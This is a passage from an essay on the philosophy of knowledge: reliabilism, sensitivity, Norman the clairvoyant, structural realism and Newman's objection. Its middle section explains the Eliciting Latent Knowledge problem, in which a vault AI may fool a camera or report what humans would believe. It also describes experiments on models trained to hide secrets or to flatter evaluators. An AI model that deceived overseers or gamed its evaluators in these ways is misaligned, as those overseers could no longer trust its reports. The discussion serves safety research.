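| Nozick's conditions | Working sensor | Sensor stuck on "bright" |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on | Yes | Yes |
| The agent believes it | Yes | Yes |
| If the lamp were off, the agent would not believe it was on | Probably (0.8) | No |
| If the lamp were on, the agent would believe it | Probably (0.9) | Yes |

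The stuck sensor does better on the last condition, but only because it reads "bright" in all circumstances. It fails the sensitivity condition, and it fails Goldman's test because the lamp is on only half the time in the long run. So both theories explain why the agent with the stuck sensor doesn't know that the lamp is on, even when the agent is right.

The working sensor satisfies the conditions only with some probability. Sherrilyn Roush's probabilistic version of Nozick's theory suits the lamp agent better, but any such theory needs a threshold for how high the probability must be.

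Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson prefer a condition called *safety*, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. If an electrician rewires the lamp so that it almost never goes off, the belief of the agent with the stuck sensor becomes safe. But it is hard to accept that the agent knows the lamp is on, since the agent would believe the same thing in a dark room.

Under Nozick's conditions for knowledge, which include sensitivity, you know that you have hands, because if you had lost them in an accident you would have noticed. But you don't know that you are not a handless brain in a vat receiving misleading experiences, because if you were, you would still believe you weren't. Nozick accepted this awkward combination, which critics call an "abominable conjunction".

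Whether an agent knows something can also depend on events that never happen. Suppose the prankster stands beside the sensor, ready to switch on the torch if the lamp goes off. The lamp stays on, so he does nothing. The agent's belief has the same cause as before, but it is no longer sensitive. Goldman had made a similar point in 1976, when he required a perceiver to be able to rule out the *relevant* alternatives, roughly the realistic ones, which would not include a prankster on the other side of the world.

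### Norman the clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour's best-known objection to reliabilism, from 1980, concerns a man called Norman. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence about whether such powers exist or whether he has one. One day this power makes him believe, without any accompanying image, that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, but BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to hold it, and concludes that reliability is not enough for justification.

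The lamp agent is rather like Norman, because it has no reason to think that its sensor works. Goldman had already added a clause for people who have evidence against their own powers. Such a person's belief is unjustified if they could have used another reliable process, such as thinking about that evidence, and doing so would have led them to give up the belief. But Norman has no such evidence, so the clause doesn't apply to him.

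Jack Lyons replies that a belief formed without inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, as our senses did. Readers probably imagine that Norman acquired his power suddenly, perhaps from radioactive waste. If so, Lyons can agree that Norman's belief is unjustified and still hold that an agent that learned to use its sensor has justified beliefs.

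Goldman later suggested instead that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, and that clairvoyance resembles items on the bad list. This may well explain our reaction to Norman, but it doesn't show whether the reaction is correct.

Requiring Norman to have a reason to trust his clairvoyance may also ask too much, because he would presumably need a reason to trust that reason, and so on without end. Olsson points out that reliabilism avoids this regress because it doesn't make knowledge depend on a further justified belief. Norman probably seems irrational because, unlike a dog that trusts its nose, he is an adult who could ask where his belief came from.

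### Animal and reflective knowledge

Sosa's distinction between two kinds of knowledge explains why we judge Norman and the dog differently. *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, for instance if one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. *Animal knowledge* is a belief that is true because of the believer's competence. *Reflective knowledge* also requires a competent view of why the belief is trustworthy. On this account, Norman could have animal knowledge of where the President is, but he lacks reflective knowledge.

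A lamp agent with a good enough sensor would also have animal knowledge. To take a small step towards reflective knowledge, it could keep a second number for the probability that its sensor is stuck on "bright", starting at 1 in 1,000. A stuck sensor always produces a run of bright readings, but a working one does so less and less often as the run gets longer:

| Bright readings in a row | Probability with a working sensor | Resulting probability that the sensor is stuck |
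|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.005 |
| 31 | 0.00095 | 0.51 |

After 31 bright readings, the agent should think the sensor is more likely stuck than not. It should also lower its probability that the lamp is on from about 0.97 to 0.73, since readings from a stuck sensor provide no evidence about the lamp.

About a fifth of the time, an agent with a working sensor and one with a stuck sensor will get the same five readings and go through the same internal states. It would be odd to call one more reasonable than the other. Critics of reliabilism make this point by imagining people whom a demon deceives with experiences exactly like ours. These people's beliefs seem as justified as ours, although their perception is completely unreliable. The best response is probably to distinguish being reasonable from knowing, and to say that the agent with the stuck sensor is reasonable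 but doesn't know that the lamp is on.

The extra number would not satisfy BonJour, because the agent takes the figure of 1 in 1,000 on trust. Giving the agent a way to check that figure would only introduce something else it hasn't checked. Reflection can improve an agent's knowledge, but it has to start from something the agent relies on without checking.

### Knowing facts and understanding a subject

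The lamp agent doesn't grasp why anything happens in its environment. If "knowing an environment" means understanding it, this is another reason to deny that the agent knows its environment. But knowing a single fact doesn't require such understanding. A child can know that the kettle is hot without any idea of how it heats up.

In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig treats understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and other connections within a large body of information. Someone could know hundreds of facts about the Comanche without seeing how those facts help explain why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America for so long. Kvanvig also thinks that understanding is compatible with the kind of luck Gettier described. A reader who grasps the explanation understands the subject, even if her sources were accurate only by luck.

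Catherine Elgin argues that understanding can include falsehoods. Copernicus wrongly thought that the planets' orbits were built from circles, but his theory gave people a better understanding of the solar system than Ptolemy's, even though it did not predict the planets' positions much better. By contrast, the network trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, but its answers about forces fitted no sensible law.

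An agent can therefore have either prediction or understanding without the other. The lamp agent has at most a very limited understanding. It can use the reading to work out whether pressing the lever will bring food, but it can't explain why the lamp goes on or what would happen if someone cut the wire.

### Looking for knowledge in a shipping container

Armstrong, Goldman and Nozick all start with someone who has beliefs. Alex Flint tried to do without this assumption in *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts on an AI alignment forum. Flint asks what it would mean, in terms of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system, and considers several simple definitions but rejects each one.

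One candidate definition is that knowledge accumulates in a region when the mutual information between the region and its surroundings increases. This works for a computer inside a shipping container that uses a camera to find an object and records its position. Over many repetitions with the object in different places, the mutual information between the computer's memory and the object's position would increase as each search went on, however the computer encoded the position.

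But light from the object also falls on the computer's case, where it disturbs electrons and leaves tiny traces. In principle, these traces could carry as much information about the object's position as the memory does. Flint concludes that mutual information does not measure whether the information is useful and accessible.

One could reply that light from everything else in the container would scramble the traces on the case, just as a coded message provides no information about the original to someone without the key. This may save the definition from that example, but it doesn't help with self-knowledge. A computer that uses a microscope to draw a diagram of its own circuits is surely learning something. But its mutual information with itself always equals its entropy, regardless of what it has learned, so by this measure even a rock is a perfect map of itself.

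*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), a later post in the series, considers an obvious remedy, which is to count only information that affects what an agent does. It rejects this as a complete definition too, because an accurate map of a coastline seems to contain knowledge even if the ship carrying it sinks before anyone uses it. To include the map, a definition would have to refer to what an agent *could* do with the information, which would reintroduce the agents that the series was meant to avoid.

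### The diamond in the vault

The difference between tracking a sensor and tracking the world has become a practical problem in AI safety. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, introduced the problem with a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many locks and machines that only an AI system can operate it, and people can see the diamond through a camera.

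The system's predictor takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted images look good to people. Some of these actions will protect the diamond, but others might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

If the predictor can forecast the images correctly even when the camera has stopped showing the room, it must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore find it natural to say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They propose training a second part of the network, the *reporter*, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it only on situations where they were sure of the answer.

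Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's variables. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the images and the actions would believe.

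| What happens | Camera shows a diamond? | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, with its edges showing | Yes | No | No |
| A thief fakes the images in a way no person could detect | Yes | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases, and the reporters give the same answers in all of them. Their answers differ only in the last case, which people would label wrongly. If any such mistakes got into the training data, the human simulator would fit the data better than the direct translator, because it would copy the mistakes.

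Nozick's conditions help to explain what is wrong with the human simulator. While a weak system runs the vault, the simulator's answers are sensitive: if the diamond were gone, people could tell, so the simulator would answer "no". When a stronger system takes over, the most likely way to lose the diamond may be a theft that leaves the images looking normal. The simulator would then still answer "yes". It has not changed, but a once far-fetched alternative has become relevant, much as happened when the prankster arrived. The search for actions that look good makes such a theft even more likely.

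Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the training data. In one, a person secretly tampers with the vault and then labels the result. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of.

A network may learn to predict something long before anyone can explain it, even if AI assistants help people learn more. For instance, a system that explains why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train than a future version of AlphaFold, which only predicts the resulting shape. People could also adopt the variables of whichever model predicts best, but those variables might not include anything recognisable as a diamond.

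ARC was looking for a method that would work in the worst case, so it rejected any proposal for which it could describe one plausible failure. Its arguments therefore don't show that training would usually produce the human simulator.

### The problem in 2026

Nobody has found a general solution, and a recent theorem explains part of the difficulty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable, whether or not it is true. They prove that no training method can guarantee honesty if it does not favor some agents over others that are equally capable. Even with perfect feedback during training, such a method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data. If the evaluator makes mistakes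 in a learnable pattern during training, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it gives no probability for the bad outcome. It also does not rule out methods that favour some agents over others, for example by examining their internal states. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so their analysis excludes the possibility that the best predictor has no variable for the diamond.

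Experiments have had some success finding what a model's answers leave out. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes of the middle layers could often still recover the correct answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. The most effective way to reveal the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue.

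Both results show that a model can carry and use information that its answers contradict. But the researchers had planted the errors and secrets, so they knew what to look for. In the vault case, nobody would have the right answer to compare with the probe's output.

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of the approaches in the 2021 report as alternatives ARC no longer pursues. ARC now studies how to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. If researchers understood why a model's answers were accurate in training, they might be able to predict when the answers would stop being accurate. Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the project about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

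### Changes that would reveal the difference

Testing whether an agent tracks the world or only its sensor requires breaking the usual connection between the two and making sure the agent has some evidence of the break. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather reporter that learns its station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A reporter that tracks the wind will then rely on the other measurements or on how windy it usually is, while one that tracks the gauge will keep answering "no wind". Without any sign that the gauge had jammed, both kinds of agent could give the same answer.

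For the vault, the most informative change is to remove the diamond while keeping the images the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals from a public contest, describes a strategy that uses pairs of situations that differ in this way. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, because the images are identical. The direct translator can give different answers, because the predictor also receives the planned actions, which differ. However, a reporter could also give different answers just by detecting that somebody had touched the wiring. The pairs would therefore have to include harmless repairs as well as thefts.

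Experimenters could also keep the facts fixed and change the evaluator. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge other people's answers to one-digit additions. The rewards often favoured agreeing with wrong answers, and each prompt included a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the label indicated a stricter evaluator than any in training, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect.

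The rate rose again when the labels described evaluators who were easier to sway. The sums were the same, so the model's answers tracked the evaluator as well as the arithmetic. Harris and colleagues intended this, and hope that describing an ideal evaluator will lead the model to answer truthfully. In the vault case, though, a model might treat the ideal evaluator as a very clever person watching the same images, who could still be fooled.

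All these tests require someone who knows the right answer. The experimenters can remove the diamond, or check the vault in person afterwards, but they can only stage thefts they know how to carry out. A reporter that simulated the best-informed person available could pass every test and still report the diamond as safe after a theft nobody had thought of.

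## Is there more to know about the world than how it changes?

The lamp agent would work equally well with a valve and a pressure gauge, so its three numbers contain nothing specific to lamps. But lamps and valves behave differently in many other ways. A lamp goes out if someone cuts its wire, and it warms a hand held next to it. An agent with a perfect model of every transition in the world would know all of this, including what each electron in the filament would do in any circumstances. It is less clear whether the agent would also know what lamps and electrons are, beyond what they do.

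### Structure without qualities

In *The Analysis of Matter*, Bertrand Russell (1927) argued that perception can teach us only the structure of the physical world. He assumed that our perceptions have causes outside us, and that different perceptions have different causes. If you hear two notes at once, for example, two physically different events have reached your ear. Since notes form a series from low to high, their causes must form a series too, ordered by some feature that corresponds to pitch. But you can't infer that this feature is anything like a sound. Similarly, you can infer from the difference between blue and red that their causes differ, but you can't infer anything about the cause of blue from its blueness.

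Helmholtz had held a similar view of sensations as signs, but Russell could define structure exactly. Two relations have the same structure if there is an isomorphism between them, like the one between the links in the house agent's map and the doors in the house. The two relations then share all their mathematical properties. For example, if note A is higher than note B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C, and the same pattern must hold among the notes' causes. Russell recommended "complete agnosticism" about everything in the physical world except its structure.

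He recognised that even our knowledge of structure has gaps, because different causes can produce the same perception. When a man half a mile away frowns, he looks the same to us as before.

### Any four objects will do

A year later, the mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, showed that if we know only structure, we know almost nothing. Suppose one switch in a room controls three lamps. The relation "controls" then has a structure, W: it holds between the switch and each lamp, and between no other pair. Someone who knew only the structure could say that there are four things and some relation R among them with structure W. They couldn't say what R is, so they couldn't say that one thing *controls* the other three.

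Newman's objection is that this is true of any four things. Take a teapot, a violin, an oak tree and the Moon:

1. Number the places in the structure, so that place 1 is related to places 2, 3 and 4, and no other places are related.
2. Assign one object to each place, for example the teapot to place 1 and the others to places 2, 3 and 4.
3. List the matching pairs: teapot and violin, teapot and oak tree, teapot and Moon.
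4. Let R be the relation that holds between two things exactly when they form a pair on this list, in that order.

We built R to have structure W. In the logic Russell used, any such list defines a relation, so R exists even though the teapot has nothing to do with the Moon. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and a relation can include or omit each pair, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, relations among them. Exactly four of these have structure W, one for each object that could take the place of the switch.

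The same steps work for any structure and any number of objects. So from the claim that some relation has a given structure, we can infer only that there are enough objects for that structure. Newman's problem is worse than the uniqueness problem for mental maps, where one map fits many different things, because it remains even after we have settled which things the claim is about.

Russell wrote to Newman that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed this himself. He said he had never really meant that we know only structure. He had assumed that perceptions and unperceived events could overlap in space and time, and that we know this relation from our own perceptions. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini 2017) argues that the printed letter is missing a "not", so there is some doubt about how much Russell conceded.

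### Theories with their terms removed

Newman's objection became important again when philosophers of science revived Russell's idea. *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument* (Smithson, 2017) describes the example John Worrall used in 1989. Augustin Fresnel's theory treated light as a disturbance in the ether, a medium that turned out not to exist. But his equations for light passing between two materials survived unchanged in James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory. Worrall concluded that Fresnel had been wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. *Structural realists* generalise from cases like this and believe only what successful theories imply about the structure of things we can't observe.

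Many of them state this structure with a *Ramsey sentence*, named after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. We obtain it by replacing a theory's terms for unobservable things with variables. For example, a small theory might hold that if a radium atom decays, a nearby Geiger counter clicks. Its Ramsey sentence is

∃X ∃Y ∀x ((Xx and Yx) → there is a click)

or, in words, "there are two properties such that if anything has both of them, there is a click". Radium and decay have disappeared, but the click remains because we can observe it.

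This Ramsey sentence is true even in a world without radium, because X could be a property that nothing has. A stricter theory might add that each click comes from the decay of a different atom. Its Ramsey sentence would require a property X and a relation R such that each click has R to a different thing with X. But if the counter has clicked three times, any three unobserved objects would make it true, because we can pair each click with a different one.

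Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* (1985), argued that this happens with every consistent theory. If the theory's observable consequences are true and there is the right number of unobserved objects, its Ramsey sentence is true. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, give a more careful version, because a Ramsey sentence can be false even when its observable consequences are true. Its truth is guaranteed only if the original theory holds in some system of objects and relations that exactly matches the observable part of the world and has the right number of unobservable objects.

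On either version, a structural realist who asserts only the Ramsey sentence hardly disagrees with someone who believes only in the clicks. They disagree at most about how many unobserved objects there are.

### Which relations count?

Newman anticipated the objection that the list with the teapot isn't a real relation. He called a relation fictitious if it consists only of the pairs it holds between, and then showed how to replace it with one that isn't fictitious. Suppose we name the teapot *a* and the other objects α, β and γ. The relation "has a Latin letter as its name, while the other has a Greek one" is trivial but real, and it holds between exactly the pairs on the list.

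In 1983 the American philosopher David Lewis suggested that only *natural* properties and relations should count, roughly those that make things genuinely alike. This would exclude names and arbitrary lists. Smithson reports two worries about using this proposal to rescue structural realism. First, scientists once took being hot and being green to be natural properties, but each turned out to cover a mixture of physical conditions, and the same may happen to the properties they now consider natural. Second, someone who knew only the structure couldn't tell which relations were natural.

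A simpler remedy is to put causation back into the claim. The claim that one thing *controls* three others is true of the room and false of the teapot, since moving a teapot does nothing to a violin. An agent can test it by forcing the switch into a new position and checking whether the lamps change. But the claim is then no longer about structure alone, as Newman recognised. He thought Russell would have to admit that we directly understand a relation such as "causal proximity", and he asked why we shouldn't then directly understand other qualities.

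That is a serious objection to Russell's view, but it does much less damage to the idea that an agent could know the world by knowing its transitions. A transition function tells us which states follow which, and what each action would bring about. It is therefore about time and causation from the start. (If we removed this information and kept only the table of numbers, the table would fit any large enough collection of objects.)

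Other replies also depend on causation. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis (2003) argues that a claim is not trivial just because someone could reach the same result by pure reasoning. We can work out that 133 + 123 = 256 without observing anything, but if we count two piles of objects and get 256, we still learn something about the piles. Similarly, set theory can supply any structure we like, but only observation shows which one a physical system has.

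The comparison is helpful, but it supports a different claim from the one Newman attacked. The piles might not have contained 256 objects, and the relation that produced our readings might not have had structure W. But any four objects are bound to stand in *some* relation with structure W, however much work it took to discover that structure. Votsis's reply therefore succeeds only if we can pick out the relation as the one that produced the readings. Frigg and Votsis describe a version that does this, in which relations outside us cause the relations we perceive.

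*Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* (Champagne, 2012) offers a different criterion, which gives priority to the structure that scientists first found in their observations over any copy that someone later constructs from it, just as only the first athlete to throw a certain distance sets the record. This gives us a reason to ignore the copies, but it doesn't explain why the original should be true of anything unobserved.

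Smithson's own reply starts from the *no miracles argument*, the reason many people believe in unobservable things. It says that a theory's success in prediction would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly right. For example, Fresnel's theory predicted a bright spot in the centre of a small disc's shadow, and experiments confirmed it. Smithson argues that structural realists who accept this argument believe more than the Ramsey sentence, because they believe in unobserved relations that help cause the bright spot, and an arbitrary list of pairs causes nothing. This makes their position non-trivial, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects the no miracles argument.

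Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, raised a harder problem in the late 1970s, when he used an argument much like Newman's to question how any theory's words get their referents. If "controls" is just a word in the theory, we could reinterpret it too, so that it refers to the list of pairs. More sentences about causation would only add more words to reinterpret. Lewis answered that words refer to natural properties and relations where they can, which would rule out the list of pairs. Michael Devitt and other defenders of causal theories of reference answered that causation itself helps to determine what a word refers to, whether or not anybody has a theory about it. The appeal to causation is convincing for the agent in the room, because the lamps respond to the switch and the agent's states respond to the lamps however anyone interprets "controls".

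### Swapping two properties

If the agent may use causal relations, it can know a great deal about the world, but it may still not know what stands in those relations. Rae Langton, in *Kantian Humility* (1998), finds this doubt in Immanuel Kant. She reads his claim that we cannot know things in themselves as meaning that we cannot know a thing's *intrinsic* properties, the ones it could have even if nothing else existed. We learn about things only when they affect us, which reveals their powers. But knowing a thing's powers doesn't tell us its intrinsic properties, because those properties don't determine its powers. God could have given different powers to a thing with the same intrinsic properties.

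Lewis reached a similar conclusion without relying on Kant. In "Ramseyan Humility", published in 2009 after his death, he imagines that science has found a complete and correct final theory. The theory identifies each fundamental property by its role, meaning what the property does according to the laws.

A very simple world shows how his argument works. In it, one property, P, makes particles attract each other, and another, Q, makes them repel each other. If every particle that had P had Q instead, and every particle that had Q had P, particles that used to attract each other would repel each other, and we would soon notice. But if the laws also changed, so that Q caused attraction and P caused repulsion, every particle would move exactly as before, and every instrument would give the same reading.

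The theory's Ramsey sentence, which requires one property that causes attraction and another that causes repulsion, is true in both worlds, and no observation could show which one we live in. Lewis concluded that we can't know which property plays which role. He also argued that a property found nowhere in our world could have played P's role without any observable difference.

Lewis thought that two different worlds fit one description, whereas an agent that stores 1 − *m* instead of *m* harmlessly relabels the same lamp. He also thought that our words still refer, since "mass" refers to whatever property plays the role of mass. Physicists can therefore refer to a property and predict everything it does without knowing which property it is. This didn't trouble Lewis, because he saw no reason to assume that he could know everything.

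His argument requires that P and Q could have had each other's roles. Sydney Shoemaker had denied this in 1980, when he proposed that a property is nothing more than the powers it gives to things. If being P is just having the power to attract, then the "swapped" world is our own world with two names exchanged, and there is no further fact for us to be ignorant of. Critics reply that if every property is only a power to produce other properties, which are themselves only such powers, it is hard to see what is actually there. An experiment can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree about what every experiment would show.

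Jonathan Schaffer questioned the argument in another way in 2005. No observation can rule out a demon who deceives us about everything, yet most people think they know they have hands. Schaffer asked why, if the demon doesn't stop us from knowing we have hands, the swapped world should stop us from knowing about properties. One answer is that the demon is a needlessly complicated explanation of our experience. The swapped world is exactly as simple as ours, so we have no similar reason to dismiss it.

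### Nothing beneath the structure

In the late 1990s James Ladyman and Steven French proposed a more radical way to avoid the problem, called *ontic structural realism*. As Frigg and Votsis explain it, this view holds that structure is all there is to nature, rather than something that belongs to objects with unknown qualities. If so, a perfect model of the world's structure would leave nothing out.

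Supporters draw much of their evidence from quantum physics. If you toss two ordinary coins, you get one head and one tail half the time, because either coin could be the head. Particles called bosons behave differently. If two bosons of the same kind share two states, and all their possible arrangements are equally likely, there is one in each state only a third of the time, because swapping the two bosons doesn't produce a new arrangement. This suggests that there is no further fact about which particle is which.

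The evidence is striking, but the particles could still be separate individuals, with only some combinations of their states possible. The evidence also concerns swaps between particles, whereas Lewis considered swaps between properties. A world without individual particles might still have properties that could swap roles.

A more basic objection is that relations seem to need things to relate. "Taller than" can't hold unless there are things with heights. Supporters can reply that objects exist but depend on relations, though not all of them would accept this milder view. They also need to say what distinguishes physical structure from mathematical structure, since Newman's argument shows that mathematical structure is easy to obtain. They could appeal to causation or physical necessity, but then their account of nature would include more than structure in Russell's sense.

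### Tables made of bits

The philosopher David Chalmers draws a much more optimistic conclusion from the idea that our knowledge is mainly structural. In *Reality+* (2022), he argues that a person who has spent her whole life in a computer simulation has mostly true beliefs. For example, she believes there is a table in her kitchen, and there is one. It is made of atoms, as she thinks, but the atoms are made of processes in a computer. If she found this out, she would learn something surprising about what tables are made of, as people did when they discovered atoms, but she would not learn that there are no tables.

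The argument depends on the simulation preserving causal roles. When someone in a simulation pushes a table, a process in the computer changes what she sees and feels, and where the table will be tomorrow, so something plays every causal role she believes the table plays. A recording that gave her the same experiences would not be enough, because nothing in it could have responded if she had pushed harder.

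The conclusion also has limits. Someone kidnapped and connected to a simulation last night would be badly mistaken, because she learned the word "table" from tables outside it. Even a lifelong inhabitant would be wrong about distant galaxies if the program simulated only her town, and wrong about her friends' feelings if her friends had no minds.

Putnam considered a similar case in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined brains that have always been in a vat, connected to a computer that gives them experiences like ours. Such a brain's word "vat" has no suitable causal connection with real vats. At most, it refers to whatever in the program produces the brain's experiences of vats. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought isn't about the real vat that contains it, and is false. If you are not a brain in a vat, the same thought is false for you. Putnam concluded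 that nobody who has always been in this situation could correctly think that they are in it.

Both philosophers use causal contact to explain what words refer to, but they draw different conclusions. Putnam wanted to show that the hypothesis is self-defeating. Chalmers thinks that it could be true and that we could understand it, because some words, such as "computer", stand for anything that works in the right way and so mean the same inside the simulation as outside. Chalmers's position is more plausible here, since it would be strange if a lifelong inhabitant couldn't understand the programmers when they told her she was in a simulation. Thomas Nagel pointed out that Putnam's argument is not much comfort, since it may show only that you can't express the worrying possibility in your own words.

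The main objection to Chalmers concerns space. Two cups side by side in the simulation may correspond to circuits several metres apart. Chalmers can say that the cups are next to each other in every sense that matters to their owner, because she can reach from one to the other and knock them together. Someone who thinks that being side by side also requires closeness in some underlying space will say that her belief about the cups is false. The same disagreement arises over solidity, shape and size. Chalmers needs all of these properties to consist in how things behave and affect us.

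Chalmers and Lewis can both say that "table" refers to whatever plays a certain role and that the table exists. Chalmers can also accept that its ultimate nature is unknown, because his argument requires only that ordinary beliefs don't depend on that nature. The simulation doesn't show that there is more to know about the world than how it changes. Its inhabitant doesn't know that there is a computer, or that her kitchen would vanish if somebody switched it off. Its vanishing would be another transition, so an agent with a model of every transition would already know about it and would miss only Lewis's swapped properties.

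### What evidence could change

Evidence can show that things have more structure than scientists had realised. Russell noted that atoms seemed to be among the ultimate parts of matter until physicists discovered that they consist of smaller particles. He added that no evidence could ever show that we had reached the last level. Experiments also bear on whether particles of the same kind are distinct individuals, even if they don't settle the question. Evidence could also reveal that we live in a simulation, but only if the program had detectable errors or its operators chose to contact us.

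Lewis's swap is different, because he designed it to leave every possible observation the same. Whether it leaves the agent ignorant depends partly on whether properties can exchange roles, and partly on what counts as knowing what a thing is. Ordinary standards don't require knowledge of intrinsic properties. A chemist who knows what water consists of, how its molecules hold together and how it reacts with other substances knows what water is. By that standard, an agent with a perfect model of every transition would know what lamps and electrons are.

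The best reason for a stricter standard comes from our own experience. Newman compared Russell's structural knowledge with what a blind person could learn about a picture from a description. Someone who sees the picture seems to also know what the colours are like. Russell thought that our perceptions are part of the physical world, and the only part whose qualities we know. He also thought that physics leaves open whether the rest of the world resembles them.

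If Russell was right, there is at least one case in which knowing what something does isn't enough to know what it is. Lewis disagreed, and denied that having an experience reveals its intrinsic nature. A more detailed model of the brain wouldn't settle their disagreement, because both could accept every transition in it.
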